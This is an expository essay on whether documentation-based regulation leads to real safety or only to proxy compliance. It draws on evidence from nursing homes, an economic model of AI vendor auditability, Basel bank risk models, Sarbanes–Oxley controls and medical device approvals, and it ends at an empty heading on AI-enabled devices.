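The US government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes in 2002. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that care then improved on the published measures and got worse on others. She found no evidence that homes had cut the staff and other resources they devoted to quality, so they seem to have shifted effort towards the published measures.

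The results were better for patients recovering from a hospital stay, whose unreported care improved on average. The gains were especially large at homes with high or fast-rising published scores. At low-scoring homes, unreported care stayed the same or got worse. Measured and unmeasured care may therefore have helped each other in some homes and competed in others.

Firms can also time their effort to inspections. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that American nursing homes increased nurses' hours and admitted fewer patients around their annual inspections. Nearly all of this stopped as soon as the inspectors left. The ratings therefore probably overstated the usual quality of care, but they still helped distinguish better homes from worse ones. Staying at a home with an above-median rating lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days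 by about 0.8 percentage points.

Chen and Dillender also found that when inspectors cited homes for specific failings, some citations led to lasting improvements in the area concerned. Citations with vaguer criteria and smaller fines had little effect.

### Why a vendor stops at the required level

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, identify another reason to do the minimum, which applies even if documentation takes no time away from safety work. Good records make a firm easier to punish. Their model has an AI vendor, a customer and a regulator, and it runs in three steps:

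1. The vendor chooses its auditability, t, and its harm reduction, e. Auditability means how easily others can examine the system, which depends on such things as complete documentation and contract terms that allow testing.
2. The customer sees both choices and buys the system if its auditability reaches a required minimum. The customer then chooses how much to monitor it, m.
3. Harm either occurs or doesn't. The regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is usable evidence, which is more likely when auditability and monitoring are high.

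The vendor's expected penalty is

F(θ − e)(p + Δ).

Here F is the size of the penalty, θ (theta) is the probability of harm if the vendor takes no precautions, and p is the probability that auditability and monitoring will produce evidence. The last term, Δ (delta), is the additional exposure from independent audits, which the vendor cannot weaken by being less open.

In this model, customers ask only whether a system meets the standard, so auditability beyond the required minimum wins the vendor no extra sales. Extra auditability also costs money and makes evidence against the vendor more likely. Customers monitor a more auditable system slightly less, but not by enough to cancel out the added risk. The vendor therefore stops exactly at the minimum, though it might go further if some customers paid extra for auditability.

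The customer monitors because evidence of harm helps it recover some of its losses. Its ability to recover them depends on having power over the vendor, such as a credible threat to leave. A hospital that has connected a model to its patient records and trained its staff to use it can't easily make that threat. Burnat and Davidson represent this by dividing the share of losses that the customer can recover by 1 + s, where s is now the cost of switching vendors. A switching cost of 1 halves the share, and a cost of 9 cuts it to a tenth. Customers with less to gain from evidence monitor less, so the vendor faces a smaller expected penalty and does less to prevent harm.

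### The worked example

Burnat and Davidson set the probability of harm without precautions at 0.60. Harm costs society 1, and the penalty is also 1. Reducing the probability of harm by e costs the vendor e²/2, so each further step costs more than the last, but every step up to 0.60 is worth its cost to society. The best level of harm reduction is therefore 0.60, which eliminates the harm. The vendor chooses

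e = Δ + 1 − exp(−t − m)/(1 + m),

up to that maximum. The first three rows of the table are Burnat and Davidson's cases, and the fourth applies their equations to a higher auditability requirement.

| Case | Switching cost | Required auditability | Independent audit (Δ) | Customer monitoring | Harm reduction | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs | 9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
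| Easier switching | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and independent audit | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| High switching costs and a higher requirement | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

When switching costs are high, the chance of usable evidence is only about 21%, so the vendor bears little of the cost of the harm. It therefore meets the documentation standard and stops there (proxy compliance), and harm reduction is less than half the best level. Easier switching raises harm reduction to only a little over half that level.

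The audit accounts for most of the improvement in the third row. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an audit strength of about 0.42 would eliminate the harm, however hard it was for customers to switch. The customer would then stop monitoring because there would be no harm left to detect. A penalty about 3.3 times as large would also eliminate the harm without any audit, because the vendor considers both the size of a penalty and the chance of incurring it.

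The fourth row gives a reason not to dismiss paperwork. Raising the required auditability from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly halves expected harm, a bigger improvement than easier switching achieves. Even in the first row, the existing requirement accounts for most of the harm reduction, which would still be 0.18 if the customer did no monitoring.

A higher requirement helps in the model only if more auditability makes evidence more likely. If the required documents contained nothing an investigator could use, harm reduction in the first row would fall to about 0.09, and raising the requirement would not help. A duty to keep raw test logs and let outsiders repeat the tests fits this assumption much better than a duty to publish a summary. The model also treats the costs of auditability and harm reduction as separate, so it omits the competition for staff time that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. A demanding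 documentation rule could therefore do less good than the table suggests.

Burnat and Davidson find that mandatory incident reporting and liability for harm also lead the vendor to do more to reduce harm. Reporting helps only if incidents reach the regulator in usable form, so a duty as narrow as SB 53's would probably add little. An auditor who shares the vendor's interest in looking rigorous would also add little.

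Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data. The model has only one vendor, so it can't show whether a rule favours some firms over others. It also covers only one sale, so the vendor can't build a reputation. It assumes that customers can see exactly how much the vendor has done to reduce harm, which a real hospital would have to guess.

### Compliance inside companies

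A company's managers can create the same incentives for their own staff. Deng and colleagues report that some companies now include good documentation of model evaluations among employees' performance targets. These targets give staff a reason to keep up laborious work they previously did on their own initiative, but could also draw them away from other safety work if managers do not reward that work as well.

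Other safety work often gets less support. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review mention that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff described small teams working to deadlines set by product groups, and some said they had time only for superficial bias tests. Managers often resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. In several studies, staff feared their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise.

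Templates and toolkits can make a thin assessment look thorough. The review describes practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding which ones suited their product, then justified the model with the ones they had picked. This would have made their reports look more complete without making the models fairer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's work suggests giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An AI company could hire compliance staff to write the records so that its researchers can keep testing. But Deng and colleagues found that compliance staff often struggled to turn general policies into instructions that engineers could use, while engineers often lacked training in explaining their results to colleagues outside engineering. A separate compliance team could therefore produce good records without much influence on the product.

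Deng and colleagues call it "symbolic compliance" when a company adopts policies, documents or reviews that satisfy a regulator but leave its practices and risks largely unchanged. They compare this with Edelman's findings on equal opportunity offices and the legal scholar Ari Waldman's similar findings on privacy. They conclude only that similar dynamics "may already be emerging" in AI. Most of the studies concern older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers.

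The review also contains evidence that procedures can help. Some teams have adapted fairness checklists to their own products and built them into their normal work. Others keep databases of user-reported failures, which help them understand how their systems behave in practice. Staff also cite legal requirements when they ask managers for money and people, so a rule that mainly requires documents may still strengthen their case for doing the underlying work.

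Whether a firm goes beyond documentation depends largely on whether the people who review the records can stop a product. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 practitioners in 2023, eight of whom worked in organisations with an internal board that reviewed algorithms. Three of the eight boards had no power over decisions. One of these three was the only board at a technology company, and it reviewed documentation as part of the release process. At the two financial firms, the boards reviewed every model and looked harder at the riskier ones, and models needed their approval.

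A board that reviews only documents can still have decision-making power. One of the health sector boards reviewed only documentation but made decisions by unanimous vote. All three boards whose members served as part of their jobs had decision-making power, compared with two of the five that relied on volunteers. Eight boards are too few to establish a pattern, but boards whose members are paid for their time may be more likely to have formal authority.

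The boards also differed in how they judged their success. One health sector board counted the problems it had caught before deployment, and another counted registered tools and completed reviews. The technology company's board had not yet chosen a measure. Counting completed reviews gives a board a reason to finish more of them, whether or not the reviews change any product. Hadley and colleagues nevertheless consider such boards among the more effective forms of internal oversight. Seven interviewees whose organisations had no board, including three in the technology sector, thought one would be promising.

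## What happened when banks' own risk models set their capital requirements?

Banking is an unusually good test of rules that rely on a firm's own account of its risks, because researchers can compare what banks told supervisors about their borrowers with how many of those borrowers later failed to pay.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than from depositors and other lenders. A bank that lends €100, using €8 of capital and €92 of deposits, can lose €8 before depositors or their public insurer lose anything. Shareholders often prefer less capital than is best for society, because other people bear some of the losses if the bank fails. Regulators therefore set a minimum.

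Under Basel I (1988), the first international agreement on bank capital, regulators sorted loans into broad categories and gave each a "risk weight". Banks needed capital worth 8% of their weighted loans. Company loans had a weight of 100%, so a €100 loan required €8 of capital however risky the company was. This gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers, who paid more interest.

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to calculate capital requirements if supervisors approved the models. The main input is the probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to meet its debts within a year. With standard assumptions about the other inputs, a probability of 0.38% gives a risk weight of 65%, so an unsecured loan of €100 needs about €5.20 of capital. At 0.54%, the weight is 76% and the loan needs about €6.10. The bank records its own estimate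 of this probability, and a lower estimate saves it money by reducing the capital it needs.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses central bank data on large loans from 2008 to 2012 to study the 45 German banks that adopted their own risk models for capital requirements. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, once they had the staff to examine a model and were satisfied with it. For several years, each bank's estimates therefore affected its capital requirements for some loans but not for others, whose models were still awaiting approval. The bank reported a probability of default for both groups.

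Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of these banks, and only one has moved its loan to an approved model. Both banks estimate the chance that the manufacturer will default in the next year, which doesn't depend on the terms or collateral of either loan. Behn and colleagues compared thousands of such pairs. For the same firm in the same year, the reported probability of default was 22 to 29% lower where it affected required capital. The 22% estimate also allows for differences between the banks in each year. For a typical borrower, correcting the gap would have raised required capital by 12.5 to 17.5%.

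The borrowers' later defaults suggest the lower estimates were the wrong ones. For loans under approved models, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8%, and 2.6% of the loans defaulted. For loans whose models were still awaiting approval, they reported 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. Estimates under approved models were too low in all five years, through a downturn and a recovery, so the 2008 crisis alone can't explain the underestimates.

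Behn and colleagues then calculated how much capital the banks would have needed if they had used actual default rates instead of the reported probabilities. They divided the loans under approved models into four groups with the same number of loans in each.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported probability | Capital per €100, using reported probabilities | Capital per €100, using actual defaults | Extra capital needed |
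|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.12% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 | €24.4 billion |
| 0.12% to 0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 | €5.7 billion |
| 0.39% to 1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 | €3.4 billion |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 | €1.2 billion |

The total is €34.7 billion, 76% more than the banks had to hold against the unsecured part of these loans. Most of it comes from the borrowers that looked safest. The capital formula is steepest at low probabilities of default, so a bank reduces its capital requirement most by lowering its estimates there.

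Honest mistakes could explain some of the error in the first row, because any group of loans selected for low estimates will include borrowers whose risk the bank underestimated by accident. But honest mistakes should also make the highest estimates too high, and those estimates were too low as well.

The banks seem to have known about the extra risk, because they charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under approved models and 7.9% on the others. For loans to the same firm in the same year, the gap was one to two percentage points. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on defaults. Behn and colleagues had to work out interest rates from loan balances and company accounts, and their same-firm comparison of rates used 1,677 observations, compared with about 50,800 for the reported probabilities.

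Banks underestimated risk by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. They did not simply lower their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to an approved model, which supervisors might have noticed. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a firm's managers, out of their assessments.

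The supervisors' checks did have some benefit, since approved models were better than those awaiting approval at predicting which borrowers would default. The approved models ranked borrowers well but understated the risk of nearly all of them. The understatement was smaller for the 0.1% of firms in the sample that had a credit rating from an outside agency, perhaps because supervisors could have compared the bank's estimate with the rating.

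### Who could afford a model?

Of the 1,603 German banks in the sample, only 45 applied to use their own models. These banks had average assets of €133 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for the rest. To win approval, a bank needed data, specialist staff and an extensive risk management system, and only a large bank could spread the cost over enough loans.

Regulators had meant to compensate these banks with slightly lower capital requirements. Applying the new formula to loans whose models were still awaiting approval would have cut their average risk weight from 61.6% to 59%. The average for loans under approved models was 49%. The two groups contained different loans, but even when the same firm had a loan in each, the weight under the approved model was five to seven percentage points lower than the formula implied for the other loan.

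The 45 banks used the advantage to increase their lending by about 9% relative to other banks between the two years before the reform and the two years after it. As regulators had intended, their lending grew most among borrowers with low reported probabilities of default, but these estimates were also the least accurate.

This selection effect favoured banks that could pay for certification. The study doesn't show that they were worse lenders than the small banks. But they started with less equity relative to assets, averaging 4.2% in 2006 against 6.4% at the other banks, and the failure of a large bank usually does more damage. Among the 45, banks with less capital understated risk more, while the largest understated it somewhat less. Size seems to have mattered mainly for getting a model approved.

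### Could honest banks have produced the same figures?

Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud and consider several other explanations. One is a "winner's curse". If several banks make honest but imperfect estimates of a firm's risk, the most optimistic bank may offer the best terms and win the loan. The central bank then sees only the winner's estimate, which is too low on average. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out, but it does not easily explain why the winning banks charged higher interest.

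Most of the problem came from new loans rather than those already in the portfolio. This fits poorly with another possible explanation, that banks sought early approval for the models that made their borrowers look safest. The mismatch between risk weights and losses was larger under the version of the rules that gave banks more freedom, which is evidence against the idea that rigid rules left banks stuck with approved models they knew were out of date. There were too few data to confirm this difference with a full statistical test.

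Loans under approved models defaulted more often than other loans in good years as well as bad. This suggests that their higher interest rates were not payment for the risk that many borrowers would default together in a recession. If they had been, these loans should have done better than the others in good years.

It is unclear why supervisors missed the problem. They may have been too close to the banks or lacked the means to see it. They had to check hundreds of models, examined them one at a time and couldn't see the interest rates. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, since banks would have adapted to those too, as Goodhart's law predicts.

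They also leave open whether the reform did more harm than good. Large banks lent more, and linking capital to risk may have directed credit more sensibly even though the estimates were too low overall. But the banks had less capital to absorb losses, and the extra interest did not necessarily make up for it, because the banks using models paid out 40% of their profits to shareholders.

### Do other banks show the same pattern?

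American evidence supports the link between scarce capital and low risk estimates. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared different banks' assessments, made at the same time, of large loans they had issued jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. The difference reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, and hence its capital requirement, by about a third. The pattern was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

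The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, including their attitudes to risk, so it probably doesn't just reflect greater optimism at banks with little capital. These banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, so they seem to have been less informative as well as too low. Frankel and Kartik's model would predict this for the firms with most to gain from a good record.

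In *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large American banks and found that estimates for the same loans varied widely, but only a few banks' probabilities of default were systematically high or low. Much of the disagreement between banks may therefore be honest uncertainty, so a supervisor who finds one low estimate can't tell whether the bank deliberately understated the risk.

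### Comparing forecasts with losses

Before Basel II, regulators had a partial remedy for one kind of risk, that of trading losses. Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies report their "value-at-risk", a loss that their trading should exceed on only one day in 100. Supervisors check this forecast by counting the days on which losses exceed it, which is called backtesting.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) explain in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that a bank with up to four breaches in the past year has had to hold three times its ten-day value-at-risk in capital. The multiplier rises from 3 to 3.4 at the fifth breach and reaches its maximum of 4 at the tenth.

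The penalty is modest compared with the capital a bank can avoid holding by understating its risk. Suppose its true value-at-risk is €100 million, so it should hold €300 million. If it reports €70 million, it holds €210 million at first and only €280 million at the highest multiplier. A bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter therefore holds less capital than an honest bank even after the maximum penalty. Supervisors can also examine the bank more closely or withdraw approval of its model, but only after the breaches happen, so a bank short of capital may still choose to understate its risk.

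Begley and colleagues examined large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Over the whole period, the banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the 0.63 or so that an accurate model would produce. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009, so the banks' reports were least reliable during the crisis, when supervisors most needed them. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter.

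Some of the breaches in the crisis must have come from sudden market movements that models built in good faith also missed. The design of the penalty helps separate these from breaches at banks that deliberately understated their risk. A bank that reaches five breaches faces closer supervision as well as a higher multiplier, and a sixth or seventh breach then adds less to the penalty. Banks just above that threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. The quality of their models is unlikely to have changed so sharply there, so the penalty probably restrained banks until they had incurred most of it.

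Banks can also lower their reported risk without breaking any rule. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk depends on choices such as the simulation method and how far back the data go, and that banks with little equity tend to choose less conservative methods.

Regulators still use backtesting. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that the Federal Reserve made JPMorgan hold billions of dollars more in capital after the market turmoil of spring 2025.

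Backtesting works much less well for loans than for trading, because a trading desk produces about 250 results a year while a borrower produces one. If a model covered 100 of the safest borrowers in the German study, defaults were independent, and the reported default probability of 0.06% were right, there would be a 94% chance of no defaults in a year. At the actual rate of 0.53%, the chance would still be 59%, so a supervisor would usually see nothing wrong. Behn and colleagues could detect the error because they pooled data from many banks and years. Backtesting AI developers' forecasts of rare disasters would face the same difficulty.

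Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, shows that a regulator could in principle make banks report honestly by penalising those whose losses were very unlikely under their own models. This can fail when optimistic and cautious models differ only in their forecasts of extreme losses, because the regulator then learns that a bank was too optimistic only after it has collapsed and can't pay a penalty.

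### Limiting the reward for a low estimate

Since penalties work poorly for rare losses, regulators have also tried to limit how much a bank can gain from its own model. The 2017 revision of the Basel III rules introduced an "output floor". A bank multiplies the value of each asset by its risk weight and adds up the results, once using its approved models and once using the regulator's standard weights. It must base its capital requirement on the first total or 72.5% of the second, whichever is higher.

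Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, repeat the Basel Committee's example of a bank with risk-weighted assets of 76 under its own models and 140 under the standard weights. The floor is 101.5, so at 8% the bank must hold 8.12 of capital instead of 6.08, which is still less than the 11.2 that the standard weights alone would require. Once a bank is at the floor, reporting lower probabilities of default no longer reduces its capital requirement. Becoming safer doesn't reduce it either, unless the standard weights reflect the improvement.

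The floor is being phased in too slowly for anyone to know yet whether it works. The European Union set it at 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and it will reach 72.5% in 2030. For the bank in the example, a 50% floor is 70 and has no effect, while a 55% floor raises its total from 76 to 77. Some loans will have easier treatment until at least 2032.

Colliard's model is a reason for caution, because limits of this kind can restrict lending by safe banks whose low risk figures are correct. Interest rates then rise, and riskier banks that the limit doesn't affect can profit more by understating their risk and lending more. The result assumes that banks choose their models strategically, and nobody has yet tested it against the European floor.

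The evidence for sending in inspectors is better. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed banks' models, initially planning more than 200 on-site examinations. According to Arnal and Lannoo, it made more than 5,000 findings and raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it reviewed. At a capital requirement of 8%, that increase equals about €22 billion of capital. Large differences between banks remained, which is part of Arnal and Lannoo's case for keeping the floor. The review's totals don't show how well the corrected estimates predicted later defaults.

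The United States has instead proposed removing most of the models. The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), published in March, would have the largest banks use regulators' formulas for loans and operational risk, and keep their own models only for market risk. *US blows the floors off Basel III* describes this as abandoning a floor that American regulators had fought to include in 2017. Arnal and Lannoo disagree, because a floor has little effect where banks no longer use their own models. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in May that the plan had no deadline, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*.

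The American proposals also address a simpler way for banks to look safer. The biggest banks face a capital surcharge that depends partly on their size and activities at the end of the year, so they can lower it by shrinking briefly in December. The Federal Reserve would instead use averages over the year for some of these measures.

In Europe, banks have lobbied to weaken the floor. In July 2026, the European Commission said in its *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness* of the banking sector that it would assess the floor's impact and review the temporary exceptions. MLex expects the Commission to propose legislation in early 2027, according to its *EU Banking competitiveness report and proposals*.

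### When auditors check a company's controls

American accounting law offers evidence on a different remedy, which is to make firms document their internal controls and have an outsider check them. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess the controls behind their financial reports, such as rules on who must approve a payment. At larger companies, the outside auditor, whom the company pays, must also give an opinion on the controls.

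The process can improve accounts. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) found in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation on Accrual Quality* that companies reporting weak controls had less reliable earnings figures. The figures improved where auditors confirmed that the company had fixed the weaknesses.

Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay complying with Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX). *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of that line and found that compliance led companies to report earnings more cautiously, but cost small companies enough to lower their market value overall. *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found signs that some companies stayed small to avoid the rule,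 for example by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders.

Congress permanently exempted the smaller companies from the auditor's check in 2010. *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that those which failed to disclose weak controls, and so did not fix them, lost $719 million in later earnings. The check may therefore have been worth its cost for some exempt companies.

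Even with auditors involved, many companies reported sound controls when they had serious weaknesses. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that only a minority of companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls had disclosed the weaknesses at the time. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found that, after a correction, companies that had disclosed their weaknesses were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits and to replace their managers than companies that hadn't. One possible reason is that managers who have reported a weakness can't later claim they didn't know about it.

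## Do medical device approvals reward safe devices or complete files?

Medical device regulators also rely on files that manufacturers write, but here a wrong decision can lead to a failed pacemaker or a leaking implant. The manufacturer then has to recall the device, either by withdrawing it or by correcting it. Researchers can therefore compare the evidence in the files with what later happened to the products.

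The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices by risk. The riskiest, such as implantable pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance, normally from a clinical trial, that the device is safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices, such as powered wheelchairs, take the 510(k) route. The manufacturer names a device already on the market, called the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. Laboratory tests and a technical description are often enough. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that between 2008 and 2017 the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) and granted premarket approval to an average of 31.

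A predicate device may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so a long chain of products can rest on very little evidence. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two were older than the current law and had no safety data on the FDA's website. Six others lacked the summary that the law requires. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but included no results or clinical data.

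In Europe, the manufacturer of a moderate- or high-risk device hires a notified body, a private company with government authority to certify devices. Some Americans have proposed similar private verifiers for AI. The notified body reviews the manufacturer's quality system (its procedures for designing, making and inspecting the product) and, in some cases, a technical file on the design. If it approves them, the manufacturer can sell the device across Europe. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and experiments in other industries have found that auditors report differently depending on who pays them.

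### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of the European system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant manufacturer. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. The approved design specified medical-grade silicone, but PIP filled implants with a cheaper industrial grade. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015).

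TÜV's reviews did not uncover the fraud. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017), French regulators inspected PIP's premises in March 2010, after reports of safety problems had increased and the company had given inconsistent answers about them. They found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. The regulators therefore discovered the fraud only after patients had begun to suffer harm.

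In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, an analysis by another law firm, sets out what the court thought TÜV should have done. Only NuSil's gel was authorised for these implants, so TÜV needed to look for just one material. It had never visited PIP unannounced, and the court believed that a surprise visit would have revealed the other gel in stock. PIP's accounts would also have shown that it was buying too little NuSil gel for the number of implants it made. A company committing fraud would find it harder to make its purchases, stock and output agree than to write an excellent quality manual.

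TÜV replied that its job had only ever been to check the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. A French appeal court accepted this defence in 2015. In a German patient's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The law firm Bristows notes that the court also expected them to act with due diligence throughout.

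Under that ruling, a notified body could meet its ordinary duties without testing the gel. It had to look further only if there were warning signs, which a careful fraudster would try to keep out of the file.

France's highest court threw out the 2015 decision in 2018 and sent the case to a different court, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018). Appeal courts then reached very different conclusions in 2021. The Paris court cleared TÜV Rheinland of liability towards many of the claimants, according to the company's own account, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The highest court issued four more decisions in May 2023. A certifier has less reason to inspect carefully when the penalty is this uncertain and could come so many years later.

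Legislators changed the inspections more than the courts did. In September 2013, the European Commission introduced interim measures under which notified bodies were to make unannounced inspections and check samples. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, made similar duties permanent. Notified bodies must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples against the technical file. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body.

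### Recall rates by approval route

The PIP case can't show how often file-based approval fails, so researchers have turned to recalls. One study found that 71% of the most serious recalls involved 510(k) devices. That would be a low share, because about 99% of new devices reach the American market through 510(k). The study was one of several early ones that seemed to show 510(k) devices were the more dangerous.

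Dubin and colleagues avoided this mistake by following every device that entered the market between 2008 and 2017 until the end of 2019 and adjusting for how long each had been on sale.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Share with at least one recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Share with a recall of the most serious kind | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
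| Estimated chance of the most serious kind within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

At any given time after approval, devices that had passed the stricter review, premarket approval, were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled as those that had taken the other route, and 7.3 times as likely to face the most serious kind of recall. Premarket approval is for devices that can kill patients when they fail, and the FDA watches them more closely afterwards. Those differences could explain the higher recall rates, so the figures don't show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. A fair comparison would need similar devices that had gone through each route, which the rules mostly prevent.

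Comparisons within one approval route are more informative. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports on research by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues, who examined 193 high-risk treatment devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35% had faced a serious recall. The most serious kind affected 33% of devices whose main trial had no comparison group, compared with 6% of those whose trial had a concurrent one. Better evidence was therefore associated with safer devices, although only 20 devices had recalls of the most serious kind.

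Most other features of the devices and their trials did not predict recalls. The main trials typically followed patients for six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. A manufacturer can report such a trial completely and honestly without anyone knowing how the device will perform in its third year.

Manufacturers can also change a device after approval. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional modification per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. The trial in the original file may provide little evidence about a device that the manufacturer has since altered many times.

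### Devices compared with recalled devices

American rules allow a manufacturer to use a device that has had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, as the predicate for a new one. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 whose predicates they could identify, 44% had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall in its history. New devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices in a matched comparison group.

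*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger sample, 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, and also counted moderately serious recalls. Manufacturers recalled 11.4% of the devices. The chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher (plausibly about 3 to 16) for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls. Fewer than 1% of devices had such predicates, so banning their use would prevent only a small share of recalls.

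Some of this pattern would exist under any rule, because devices of the same type share the same hazards. Ventilators, new or old, are more dangerous than bandages. A critic of the two studies told RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory specialists, that companies routinely correct products and that these corrections count as recalls. His objection affects Everhart and colleagues' results much more than Kadakia and colleagues', which cover only the most serious recalls.

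Everhart and colleagues also found more recalls among devices that cited more predicates. A skilled regulatory team might be assembling an acceptable comparison from parts of several old products, in which case documentation skill would be helping a riskier device. But an unusual or complicated device might need several predicates even if the manufacturer described it honestly, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations.

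### What inspectors learn at the factory

The FDA also sends investigators to factories. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, matched 4,767 inspections between 2000 and 2006 with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants. Each inspection ended in one of three verdicts: no action, voluntary action by the firm, or official action by the FDA. Their appendix implies that, compared with a verdict of official action, the risk of a later recall was about a third lower after no action and about a quarter lower after voluntary action.

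This is encouraging because much of what investigators examine is paperwork. The appendix reproduces findings such as missing validation of a test method and a firm's failure to open a corrective-action file after changing how it controlled suppliers. The investigators could compare such records with the work they saw, and their verdicts helped predict future faults.

When the same investigator kept returning to a plant, the inspection verdicts became less reliable predictors of recalls. The risk of a recall also rose, whatever the verdict. It was 21% higher after the investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. Siemsen suggested that familiarity between managers and the investigator may allow a plant to relax its standards.

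The appendix gives some evidence that the extra risk did not arise because the FDA sends the same investigators back to troubled plants. Neither a plant's previous verdicts nor its recent recalls predicted how many times its investigator had been there before. The extra risk also appeared only when an investigator made consecutive visits, not when someone else had inspected the plant in between. Repeat investigators were about as likely as others to recommend official action, so they do not seem to have become more lenient in their recommendations. They may have missed more problems, or the plants may have learned where they looked.

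Ball and colleagues estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel, according to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017). They based the estimate on a statistical model, not a trial of rotation. Even if rotation prevented a tenth as many recalls, the extra travel would cost only about $80,000 per recall prevented.

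### AI-enabled devices

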